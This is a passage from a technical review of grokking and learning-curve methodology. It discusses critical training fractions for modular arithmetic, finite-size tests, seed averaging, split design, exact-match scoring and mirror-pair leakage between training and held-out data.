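Differences in experimental setup may explain why Varma and colleagues' result on weight decay seems to conflict with that of Power and colleagues, who found that weight decay greatly reduced the data needed. Power and colleagues compared networks with and without weight decay and stopped training at a fixed step, while Varma and colleagues always used some weight decay and measured accuracy once training had settled. Stronger weight decay can make a network generalize sooner, and so lower the critical fraction for a fixed number of steps,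 without changing the final accuracy of a very long run.

### Fixed and learned features

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why so many different networks start by memorizing. A network computes quantities called features from its input, then combines them into an answer. Early in training, the parameters of a wide network may change so little that its features are effectively fixed, and it learns only how to combine them. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which answers a new question by comparing it with each training example, using a measure of similarity fixed before training.

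They prove that this kind of learner needs a constant fraction of the table. If a kernel method treats all the symbols alike and trains on fewer than Cp² random pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a learner that always outputs zero. Here C > 0 is a constant that is the same for every modulus p.

The proof uses the fact that the symbols have no structure. If we rename them, the new table is exactly as hard to learn as the old one, so the learner can do well on addition only if it does well on every renamed version. After n training examples, its predictions are combinations of n similarity functions, one for each example. The renamed tables differ from one another in so many ways that combinations of n functions can't approximate most of them unless n is comparable to the number of cells.

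The theorem doesn't give C a useful numerical value, so we can't use it to determine whether the fraction is 5% or 50%. It also concerns squared error, and a learner could have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues say a similar result for accuracy remains unproved.

Networks can do better once their features start to change. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that if a two-layer network fits its n training pairs by a wide margin relative to its largest parameter, its error rate on all pairs is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of examples that suffices therefore grows like p^(5/3), while the table grows like p². The sufficient share of the table shrinks like p^(−1/3), so it halves when the modulus p is eight times as large.

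Their experiments fit this account. A network's features changed very little until it had fitted its training data, and then changed a great deal. Starting with much smaller parameters made the features change earlier, which could remove the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in held-out accuracy, though it also made training harder.

Evidence on whether the critical fraction falls with table size is mixed. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on 30% of the table failed to reach near-perfect accuracy modulo 61, where that share is about 1,116 pairs, but all networks exceeded 99% accuracy at six larger moduli, from 73 to 149. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, however, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a transition at around 39% to 42% of the table across many moduli up to 397. They measured the networks'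 internal organization instead of their accuracy, and stopped after 40,000 steps. Neither result contradicts the theorems, because the bound for learned features gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary.

A threshold in the learning curve also doesn't require a delay within each run. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. They measured how long each size took to generalize and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Smaller networks generalized faster than they could memorize, so those large enough to learn the task showed no delay. Larger networks memorized more quickly, and the delay appeared at roughly the size where memorization became faster than generalization. From these trends, they predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of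 network would consistently show a delay. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay with all ten seeds.

### Generalizing below the threshold

If accuracy is low below a critical fraction because the training data contain too little information, a change to the learner can help only by adding information. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, tested how a network learns with help from another. They trained a teacher network on 35% of the table for addition modulo 113. They then trained a student network on part of the table for addition modulo 107, partly on the right answers and partly by distillation, which means training it to match the teacher's output probabilities.

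Networks without the teacher generalized from 30% of the new table but not from 25% or less. At 20%, they still failed after 30,000 steps, whereas networks with the teacher generalized quickly. In another experiment, the researchers took a network that had already learned the first table and trained it on the second. With distillation, it performed well with only 10% of the new data.

The teacher supplied extra information, so the student's success doesn't show that 20% of the table was enough by itself. The two tables have the same answer whenever a + b is below 107, which covers about half of the pairs. Singh and colleagues tried to make the teacher's help more general by matching its outputs at the operation symbol, which comes before the modulus symbol. The student may have learned the concept from the teacher and used the new examples to adapt it.

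In Singh and colleagues' experiments, networks trained from scratch with their procedure did not generalize within 30,000 steps when the training fraction was below 25%. They describe generalization from scratch below that fraction as impossible, but their experiments don't show this. The network of Varma and colleagues learned addition modulo 113 from 12% of the table, though it needed about 18 million steps, 600 times as many.

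Their work also challenges the efficiency theory. Students generalized without weight decay, even while their parameters were growing, which is good evidence that generalization does not require shrinking parameters. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because distillation changes what the network is trained to do.

### What the threshold measures

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the critical data size for a source of data D and a model M as

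CDS(D, M) = min{n : expected held-out accuracy after training on n examples ≥ ε}.

This quantity is the ε sample complexity of Whitney and colleagues with accuracy in place of loss, so it also depends on ε. The training procedure and the number of steps don't appear in the formula, but a researcher must fix both before measuring the quantity.

The choice of ε hardly matters for addition modulo 113 if accuracy jumps from near chance to near 100% over a small range of training set sizes, but it matters much more for language. Zhu and colleagues induced grokking on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, by making the initial parameters ten times larger than usual. As they added data, final accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to 80% or more. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. A network can classify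 many reviews correctly from a few telling words, so its accuracy can be well above chance long before it has learned everything useful. If ε were 65% for the film reviews, the critical size would be very small, and if ε were 90%, the networks might never reach that accuracy.

The effect of network size also differs between tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size. Those of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. At each width, average accuracy was intermediate when the training set was up to about 1,000 pairs smaller. Some of this was semi-grokking, but an average can also be intermediate when some seeds succeed completely and others fail. Zhu and colleagues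 found the opposite on film reviews, where larger models needed more data.

Changing how numbers are written can also move the threshold. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained a model on whole-number arithmetic in two notations. In base 8, the model needed between 4,000 and 8,000 different integers to generalize without a long delay, while about 500 were enough in base 6. The arithmetic is the same, but digits carry differently in each base, so the model has to learn a different procedure for each.

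The following results are all for small transformers trained on modular addition. The first two come from Varma and colleagues, the next two from Zhu and colleagues, the fifth from Singh and colleagues, and the last two from Huang and colleagues.

| Network and training | Training pairs | Share of table | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table first, then a small part | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | about 70% |
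| From scratch, 18 million steps | 1,532 | 12% | 100% |
| From scratch | 1,500 | 12% | below 50% |
| From scratch, about 3,500 steps | 2,000 | 16% | near 100% |
| From scratch, modulo 107, up to 30,000 steps | about 2,860 | 25% | no generalization |
| From scratch, width 64 | 3,000 | 23% | near 100% |
| From scratch, width 32 | 4,000 | 31% | near 100% |

The rule is essentially the same in every row, and the modulus is 113 in all but the fifth. A learner restricted to rules of the form ax + by + c could find the rule from three well-chosen cells. The critical fraction therefore depends on the task, the learner (including its starting parameters) and the number of training steps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In that model, the initial parameters, the strength of the pattern, the regularization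 (penalties such as weight decay) and the number of examples relative to the input size together determine whether and when grokking occurs.

A jump can still be good evidence of learning. Whatever caused the threshold, a network that is trained on 30% of the cells and gets nearly all the others right has done far more than memorize. But the 30% threshold doesn't measure how hard addition is, and a network that fails at 25% may only need more training. A researcher can test this by extending the failed runs to see whether the jump moves. If it stays at the same fraction after a hundred times as many steps, too little training is a much less likely explanation for the failures, though a different learner might still succeed with the same data.

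## Experimental choices that change the shape of a curve

A limit on training steps can move the jump in a learning curve, as can other experimental choices that researchers often don't report. Some of these choices can hide a jump entirely or make gradual learning look sudden.

### Equal fractions of different tables

Papers on grokking usually give training set size as a percentage. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), for example, describes its main training set as 40% of the 113² possible pairs. Percentages work for comparing runs on the same table, but equal fractions of two tables can contain very different amounts of evidence. At a training fraction of 30%, each symbol in the table modulo p appears about 0.6p times, counting both positions.

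| Modulus | Pairs in the table | 30% of the table | Appearances of each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 961 | 288 | about 19 |
| 97 | 9,409 | 2,823 | about 58 |
| 113 | 12,769 | 3,831 | about 68 |

Thirty percent of the addition table modulo 113 contains about 13 times as many examples as 30% of the table modulo 31. If a network generalizes from the first but not the second, addition modulo 113 isn't necessarily easier to learn.

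Theories differ on how the number of examples needed grows with the table. In the analysis by Mohamadi and colleagues, kernel methods need a constant share of the table, while p^(5/3) examples are enough for networks that learn features, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network in which training moves each hidden unit towards a maximum of a function that depends on the data. With about p log p examples, the maxima that correspond to generalizing features remain. With too few, the units learn features that don't generalize.

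Suppose a network needs 30% of the table modulo 31. The table below shows what it would need modulo 113 under each growth rate.

| Examples needed grow like | Pairs needed modulo 113 | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| p² | 3,831 | 30% |
| p^(5/3) | about 2,490 | 19% |
| p log p | about 1,450 | 11% |

The critical training fraction is constant only in the first row. The remedy is to report both the fraction and the number of examples and to repeat the experiment on tables of several sizes.

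### Finite-size tests

Varying the table size also helps to test whether a jump is a true threshold. Physicists have the same problem with phase transitions, because even a true transition looks slightly rounded in a finite system, so they compare systems of different sizes. As the system grows, a true transition gets sharper and the fluctuations around it keep growing, whereas in a smooth crossover the sharpness and the fluctuations level off.

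Bi and colleagues applied this method to modular addition, with p as the system size. They used 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, and 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs. From each network's internal activity on held-out pairs, they calculated

m = log(variance along the five main directions ÷ variance along all the others),

which rises when a few patterns come to dominate the activity. They then made three checks:

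1. *Steepness.* The rise in m became sharper as p increased.
2. *A common crossing point.* For each p and fraction, they calculated U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets mean an average over seeds. At a genuine transition, the curves of U for different p should cross at about the same fraction. They crossed near 39%, with no significant drift as p grew.
3. *Growing fluctuations.* The peak variance of m between seeds fitted a formula that keeps growing with p better than one that levels off. The difference was 11.4 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing formulas, on which a gap above 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

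A second experiment, with six primes up to 397 and fractions one percentage point apart, put the crossing at 41.8% and raised the difference to 16.8. For this network and training procedure, the results are good evidence against a smooth crossover, although Bi and colleagues tested only one formula for it. They could not determine the type of transition. At the two largest primes, U showed signs of a switch between two distinct states, but the individual networks did not fall into two groups.

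The evidence that the threshold stays at a constant fraction is weaker. Training was limited to 40,000 steps of 512 pairs each. With 40% of the table used for training, this allowed about 2,300 passes through the training set modulo 149 but only 325 modulo 397. If larger tables can be learned from smaller fractions given enough passes, the step limit could have hidden that. The threshold also depended on the operation and was, by a rougher estimate, 41% for addition, 43% for multiplication and 47% for subtraction.

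*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats p as the system size, in 350 runs, but it examines when the transition occurs during training, so it doesn't test for a threshold in the amount of data.

### Averages over seeds

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks at one training fraction. Three reach 100% held-out accuracy and seven stay at 1%. The mean is about 31%, although no network scored near that, and an error bar of one standard deviation would run from −17% to 79%. If the number of successful seeds rises gradually with the training fraction, the mean will rise smoothly even if each network's accuracy jumps from 1% to 100%.

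The median has the opposite problem. It stays near chance until half the networks succeed and then jumps, even if the success rate rose gradually. Viering and Loog suggest showing quartiles or the whole distribution of scores at each training-set size. They note that psychologists long debated a similar effect, in which individual people's learning curves may be exponential while the average looks like a power law.

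In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that language models trained on the same mix of data can score very differently depending on the random seed. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with random parameters. They then trained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mix. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, some still scored near 0% while others scored 25% or more, and above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. Guessing would score 25%, so the jump mainly shows that the models had learned to answer in the right format, and is much weaker evidence that they had recovered any knowledge.

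In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a superficial one, and the researchers varied the share of other sentences that favored the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, mean accuracy on sentences that distinguished the rules jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But each model scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so a researcher who trained with only one seed could have concluded either that 10% was enough or that it had no effect.

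The remedy is to plot every run as a separate point and report how many succeeded. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7–65%, while 24 out of 80 narrow that range to 20–41%.

### Choosing training and held-out examples

If a researcher scores each network on all the examples left over from training, the held-out set shrinks as the training fraction grows. For m independent held-out examples and a true accuracy of a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m). At 50% accuracy on the table modulo 97, this gives:

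| Training fraction | Held-out pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,527 | 0.6 points |
| 80% | 1,882 | 1.2 points |
| 95% | 470 | 2.3 points |
| 99% | 94 | 5.2 points |

At 95%, a difference of four points between two networks could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty may be larger, because a network that misplaces one symbol will tend to get many of that symbol's pairs wrong.

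One remedy is to hold out the same pairs for every training fraction. Reserving 10% of the table gives 941 pairs and a standard error of 1.6 points at every fraction. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) took this approach for a database of learning curves from 28 learners on 265 datasets. It split off a test set and a validation set first, which left at most 81% of the examples for training. Scoring on all the examples not used for training, as Viering and Loog recommend, uses every labelled example and is reasonable for small training fractions, but a fixed set makes the points on a curve easier to compare.

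The researcher must also decide whether each larger training set should contain the smaller ones. If the sets for 20% and 25% of the table are nested, the larger set contains all 1,882 pairs from the smaller one, whereas two sets drawn independently share only about 470. With nested sets, a change in accuracy is more likely to come from the added examples, but an unlucky first set affects every later point. Yan and colleagues nested the sets within each repeat and ran 25 repeats with different splits, so their results did not depend on a single draw.

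Bi and colleagues, by contrast, gave all 50 seeds the same split at each p and fraction, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reuses one split in all its experiments. A fixed split is good for comparing networks, but it can't show how much the result depends on which pairs were in the training set.

Preparing the data before splitting it can also leak information. Yan and colleagues compared scaling the inputs by the range of the whole dataset with scaling them by the range of the training set alone. On 72 curated datasets, about 12% of the curves differed significantly at one or more training sizes.

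### Steps, passes and settings

If a researcher compares training fractions using a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller training sets get fewer steps, even though sets near the threshold usually need more. With 512 pairs per step, 1,000 passes take about 3,700 steps at 20% of the table modulo 97 and 14,700 at 80%. With a fixed limit of 100,000 steps, the network instead sees each pair more often in the smaller set, about 27,200 times at 20% and 6,800 times at 80%.

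Fixing either the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data does not keep everything else equal. Viering and Loog warn that the number of steps can depend on the size of the training set and the batch, the group of examples used in one step, so researchers should specify these precisely. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on the full set at every step, which makes steps and passes the same, but each update then averages over more examples as the training fraction grows. A practical remedy is to continue each run until its held-out accuracy has settled, and to report both steps and passes.

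A very small final batch can also create false peaks in a learning curve. Yan and colleagues noticed that the error of small neural networks peaked at the same few training-set sizes on many datasets. These sizes left only one or a few examples in the last batch of each pass, which disrupted training. With batches of 512, for example, a training set of 1,537 examples leaves a final batch of one. Rescaling the inputs to a common mean and spread seemed to remove the peaks.

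Settings tuned at one training fraction can make a model look worse at other fractions. Viering and Loog explain that the best settings may depend strongly on the number of examples, so the learner should ideally be tuned again for each training set. If a researcher chose the weight decay when training on 80% of the table, a failure at 20% may come from that choice. Tuning also needs labelled examples, so a network that trains on 20% of the table, with settings chosen on another 10%, has benefited from 30% of the labels.

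### Exact-match scores

On some tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that this scoring rule can make smooth progress look sudden. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^L.

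| Each digit right | Whole five-digit answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model could therefore improve from guessing to 50% per digit while its exact-match accuracy barely moved. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong symbols fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They varied model size, not the amount of data, but per-digit accuracy determines exact-match accuracy in the same way in both cases.

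Exact-match scoring can't explain the jumps on the addition table, where each answer is a single symbol. It also doesn't explain every jump in language models, since Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of models when they measured loss instead of accuracy. Researchers can check whether the scoring produced a jump by reporting the loss and the share of correct symbols next to the exact-match score.

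### When more data lowers accuracy

Even a well-measured learning curve can get worse with more data. Viering and Loog give a simple case in which a learner predicts the flips of a fair coin. Before any flips, it gives heads and tails equal probability, so its expected loss is 1 bit, the best possible. After one flip, it gives probability 2/3 to the side that came up. Its expected loss on the next flip is then

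½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.08 bits.

The first example made the model worse because it happened to start with exactly the right answer. With more flips, the loss returns to 1 bit.

In another pattern, called peaking, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. For some linear classifiers, the peak occurs when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements in each input. At that point, small errors in the classifier's estimates can have a large effect on its predictions. On the 72 selected datasets, Yan and colleagues found peaks in 37.5% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier.

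The test error of neural networks can show a similar peak, in a pattern called double descent. Yang, Barak and colleagues report in *Deep Double Descent* that even quadrupling the training set can hurt performance. According to OpenAI's summary of that work, also titled *Deep double descent*, the error peaks when a network is barely large enough to fit its training data. Very few solutions fit the data at that size, so fitting a few noisy labels can spoil the network's predictions elsewhere. Fitting more data takes a larger network, so adding data can put a network that was comfortably large at the peak. For some medium-sized translation models, 4.5 times as many training examples made test performance worse.

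Double descent may not affect many practical curves. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is not expected when researchers stop training early and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

In a third pattern, called dipping, performance gets worse and never recovers. Viering and Loog explain that this happens only when the learner can't represent the true rule and minimizes something other than the reported score. They cite a decision-tree program whose error on a parity rule rose with more training data, probably because it chose each branch greedily.

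Yan and colleagues found that without rescaling the inputs, 11% of curves on the 72 datasets got significantly worse at some point as training data was added. About 14% either did this or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. On the full set of datasets, the rate ranged from 2% for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, to 58% for one type of support vector machine. Yan and colleagues used default settings, so tuning might remove some of these problems. For neural networks, rescaling the inputs to a common mean and spread cut the rate on the 72 datasets from 29% to 7%.

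A fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model has lost a concept, or necessarily even that typical runs got worse. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, while average accuracy among successful runs kept rising.

### A protocol for running and reporting a curve

1. State the total number of possible examples, and give each training set as both a fraction and a count. For a table, add how often each symbol appears.
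2. Before drawing any training data, reserve one set for choosing settings and another for final scores. Keep related examples on the same side of the split.
3. Nest the training sets within each repeat, and start each repeat with a new split. Calculate any rescaling from the training examples alone.
4. Start with widely spaced fractions, then add closer ones around any jump or dip. Yan and colleagues increased the training set by about 9% at a time, compared with 41% in an earlier version of their database.
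5. Tune the settings at every fraction, or at least at the smallest, middle and largest. Count the labels used for tuning.
6. Report the batch size, steps and passes for every fraction, and extend the failed runs near a jump.
7. Use at least ten seeds, and more near a jump. Plot each run and state how many passed a threshold chosen in advance.
8. Show training accuracy, held-out accuracy and held-out loss together, with the memorization baseline. A network that fails on held-out pairs after fitting its training set has a different problem from one that never fitted it.
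9. Correct for the number of comparisons before claiming that accuracy fell. Ten fractions give 45 pairs to compare, so an overall significance level of 5% requires about 0.11% for each pair.
10. Repeat the experiment on tables of several sizes before describing a jump as a threshold at a fixed fraction.

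## Held-out examples that mirror or nearly repeat training examples

A researcher who wants to keep related examples on the same side of a split has to decide which relations matter. They can't all matter, because a model can generalize only if its training examples bear on the held-out answers. All relations of this kind are forms of shared structure. Some are part of the concept, so a model that makes full use of them has learned the rule. Others let a model get certain held-out answers without learning most of the rule, which can make a learning curve look better than it should.

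### Two laws of addition

Addition modulo 97 is associative, which means that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). A learner can use this law to fill in all 9,409 cells of the addition table from the 97 cells in one column. If it knows x + 1 for every x, then since 2 is 1 + 1, it can work out x + 2 as (x + 1) + 1, then x + 3 as (x + 2) + 1, and so on.

Addition is also commutative, meaning it gives the same answer in either order. A learner that knew the same column and only this law could fill in only the matching row, another 96 cells, because commutativity links each cell to just one other, its reverse. Commutativity also holds for multiplication, and for a table with random answers above the diagonal copied below it. A learner that knows only that order doesn't matter still has 4,753 separate answers to learn.

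Using associativity is therefore close to learning the concept itself, while commutativity allows a shortcut. A model that ignores the order of the operands can get a held-out answer right by memorizing the training example with the same operands swapped.

### Mirror pairs under a random split

A mirror pair is a held-out pair (a, b) whose reverse, (b, a), is in the training set. Suppose a random split puts n of the p² cells in the training set, so that the training fraction is φ = n/p². A held-out cell has a separate reverse unless its two numbers are equal, which gives a probability of (p − 1)/p. That reverse is one of the p² − 1 other cells, n of which are in the training set. The expected share of mirror pairs among the held-out cells is therefore

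(p − 1)/p × n/(p² − 1) = φ × p/(p + 1),

which is almost exactly φ.

Now imagine a lookup table that sorts the two numbers before it stores or looks up an answer. It gets every mirror pair right and guesses on the rest. For addition modulo 97, its scores are:

| Training fraction | Held-out pairs | Mirror pairs | Held-out accuracy | Unordered pairs seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,527 | about 1,490 | 20.6% | 36% |
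| 40% | 5,645 | about 2,235 | 40.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 3,764 | about 2,235 | 59.8% | 84% |
| 80% | 1,882 | about 1,490 | 79.4% | 96% |

The ordinary lookup table stayed at 1.03% throughout. The curve for the table that ignores order climbs steadily, and a reader could easily mistake it for the curve of a network that is gradually learning to add. The memorization baseline for a network that might ignore order is therefore about φ, the training fraction, rather than 1/97. If such a network scores 50% at a training fraction of 40%, it may have got every held-out example whose mirror is in the training set right and only 17% of the others.

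Mirror pairs can't explain the jumps to near-perfect accuracy at small training fractions, because a network that scores 99% after training on 20% of the table also correctly answers nearly all the held-out pairs whose mirrors weren't in the training set. The mirror shortcut matters most for intermediate scores and large training fractions.

Researchers still use splits that can put a pair in the test set and its reverse in the training set. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) shuffles the 9,409 ordered pairs modulo 97 and trains on half of them. It calls this a "disjoint-pair" split, and no ordered pair appears on both sides. But about 2,330 of the 4,705 test pairs should have their reverse in the training set, so a lookup table that ignores order would score about 50%.

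### Separate scores for mirrored and unmirrored pairs

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how much real networks benefit from mirror pairs. They mainly asked whether a network can keep learning while its training loss stays level or rises, and they needed to know which held-out answers it could have copied. For their experiments modulo 61 with a 33% training fraction, the formula above predicts 809 mirror pairs among the 2,494 held-out pairs. They counted between 798 and 827 in ten runs.

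A small transformer trained on 20% of the table modulo 113 was correct on 28% of the mirror pairs and 0.06% of the other held-out pairs when it first got every training pair right (medians over ten runs). Its overall held-out accuracy must have been about 6%, more than six times chance, and nearly all of that came from mirror pairs.

The 0.06% is also well below the 0.88% that guessing would give. As in Hinton's family trees, simple associations would lead to wrong answers here, because when a pair and its reverse are both held out, the network has never seen either number with the right answer.

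Modulo 61, the networks used the shortcut more fully. In eight of the ten runs, the network got 90% of the mirror pairs right within 520 training steps. After roughly 600 steps, accuracy on all held-out pairs was between 27% and 34%, close to the 32% that mirror pairs alone would give. Accuracy on the unmirrored pairs didn't reach 10% until about step 1,800. A researcher who stopped these runs after 1,000 steps would have reported a held-out accuracy of around a third for networks that could barely add. (By the end, they got over 99% of all held-out pairs right.)

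The mirror pairs affected the study's result. To pass the main test, a run had to make at least 75% of its gain in held-out accuracy while the training loss was not falling. Five of the ten runs failed because they had learned the mirror pairs too early. All ten passed when the test used only the unmirrored pairs.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then built a split without mirror pairs. They shuffled the unordered pairs and added them to the training set one at a time, each in both orders, until the set was large enough. The table compares this split with the random one. The step counts are medians, based on accuracy on unmirrored held-out pairs.

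| Split modulo 61 | Training fraction | Unordered pairs in training | 10% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 1,021–1,039 | step 1,800 | step 3,500 | step 5,400 |
| Mirror-free | 55% | 1,038–1,043 | step 1,900 | step 4,300 | step 7,600 |
| Mirror-free | 33% | 622 | – | – | not by step 15,000 |

The last row is weak evidence because it is a single run. But the first two rows suggest that the start of generalization depends on the number of different unordered pairs in the training set. A random split at 33% contains as many of these pairs as a mirror-free split at 55%. In general, a random split at fraction φ includes about 1 − (1 − φ)² of the unordered pairs, as in the last column of the earlier table. Training fractions therefore understate how much evidence a network gets about a symmetric rule, which may partly explain why Power and colleagues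 found such rules easier to learn.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) also varies which examples go into the training set while keeping its size fixed. In about half of the related pairs it considers, a random split puts both examples in the training set or holds both out. When the split did this for every pair, held-out accuracy stayed low under the same training settings. The paper concludes that a network needs enough "effective information" to recover the task, and that a threshold in the number of examples doesn't fully describe this requirement.

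### A test that also removed data

In an earlier paper, *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) tried to measure the effect of mirror pairs by deleting them. They trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table modulo 53. When they kept only one of each pair and its reverse, test accuracy peaked at 85%.

The missing 15% may not be due to mirror pairs, because removing them also made the dataset smaller, as Salah and Yevick note. A random half of the full table's 2,809 cells contains about 1,060 different unordered pairs, while half of the reduced table's 1,431 cells contains only about 715. When Salah and Yevick increased the training fraction on the reduced table to 80%, or about 1,145 pairs, the network generalized. This fits the finding that the number of unordered pairs is what matters.

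They also tried a larger modulus, 75, which brings the reduced table back to 2,850 cells. Accuracy improved substantially but still fell short of 100%. But a larger modulus also adds symbols, so this doesn't restore the original conditions. Half of the reduced table also includes only 50% of the unordered pairs, whereas half of the full table modulo 53 included about 74%.

The reduced table also has very few examples of some numbers in some positions. If the first number is never larger than the second, 52 comes first only in (52, 52) and 0 comes second only in (0, 0). This network had separate inputs for the two positions, so it had almost no examples for learning some of those inputs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoided this problem by keeping both orders of every pair and moving them together.

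### Symmetry as a step towards the rule

Mirror pairs are more than a nuisance, because a network that gives (3, 95) and (95, 3) the same answer has learned something true about addition that it could have missed. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that networks get from memorization to the rule by learning such symmetries. In their account, a network first memorizes its training examples, then learns the symmetries of the task, and only afterwards arranges its symbols into a simple shape such as a circle. Held-out accuracy rises in the second stage.

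For addition, the experiments tracked both commutativity and associativity. A violation score compared the network's probabilities for inputs that should have the same answer, and was zero when the probabilities matched exactly. Over 20 runs per task, those whose score fell below a certain level reliably reached perfect test accuracy and those that stayed above it did not, though the boundary was not perfectly sharp. Similar patterns appeared in tasks about distances on a graph and about which of two people is older, taller or heavier, where the symmetries are different.

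This correlation would appear even if symmetry were a by-product of learning to add, because any network that adds perfectly must obey both laws. The paper's stronger evidence comes from an intervention. When the training loss included a penalty for violating the symmetries, networks generalized sooner, in one setting by up to two orders of magnitude.

That setting used a training fraction of 80%, though, so with a random split, about four fifths of the held-out pairs would have their mirror image in the training set. If a penalty makes a network treat (3, 95) and (95, 3) alike, learning the answer to one effectively gives it the answer to the other. The faster learning shows that this information is useful, but not that networks without the penalty learn the same way.

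Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, found that an ordinary network may not learn commutativity first. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table modulo 113 and checked how often it gave a + b and b + a the same answer. It didn't do so consistently, even on its training data, until it generalized. (Adding a penalty for disagreement sped up generalization here too.) Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformer had a very similar design but was trained differently, and it picked up many mirror pairs early. Researchers therefore can't tell from a network's design alone whether it uses the shortcut.

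In the runs modulo 61, the network learned commutativity early and addition thousands of steps later. This is compatible with Hwang and Park's account, which also requires associativity. The delay also means that success on mirror pairs is evidence only for commutativity, the easier of the two laws. A researcher could reasonably report from those pairs that the network had learned to ignore order, but would need the unmirrored pairs to show that it could add.

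### Near-repeats in text, molecules and sequences

Outside arithmetic, researchers usually can't list every relation between examples, but they can look for repeated or very similar ones. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this for BLiMP, the 67-part grammar test that Zhang and colleagues also used. For each pair of sentences, they picked out the shortest phrase that determines which one is acceptable. In "Raymond is selling this sketch", that phrase is "this sketch", which becomes "this sketches" in the unacceptable sentence. They then searched the models' training text for both versions of each phrase and counted the test item as exposed if either appeared word for word.

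In one study, small language models were trained for 2,000 steps. On five of the six grammar sets that met the study's selection criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on exposed items 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed ones, depending on the set and the seed. There was no gap on the sixth. An average over all items would therefore have shown the models improving before they could handle phrases they hadn't seen.

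To check whether the gap was due to chance, Muckatira and colleagues divided the items at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. In most seeds for the five sets, fewer than 5% of these divisions gave a gap as large. This rules out group size as the explanation, but word frequency could still explain the gap, because phrases that occur in web text tend to contain common words, which models may learn sooner anyway. The unexposed items may not be entirely new either, since the text may have contained "this drawing" or "that sketch".

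Near-repeats can also undermine comparisons between models. The LIT-PCBA benchmark tests programs that search for drug molecules. For each of 15 protein targets, a program has to rank held-out molecules so that the few active ones come near the top. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both the training and held-out sets, counting molecules as the same if they differed only in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms. For one target, ALDH1, they also found 323 pairs of very similar active molecules with one in the training set and the other in the held-out set.

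They then tested a baseline with no learned parameters, which scored each held-out molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. For the median target, active molecules were 4.15 times as common in the top 1% of the baseline's ranking as in the whole held-out set. Two recent neural networks that use the molecules' three-dimensional shape had the same median but somewhat higher means, at 4.66 and 5.21 compared with 4.35 for the baseline.

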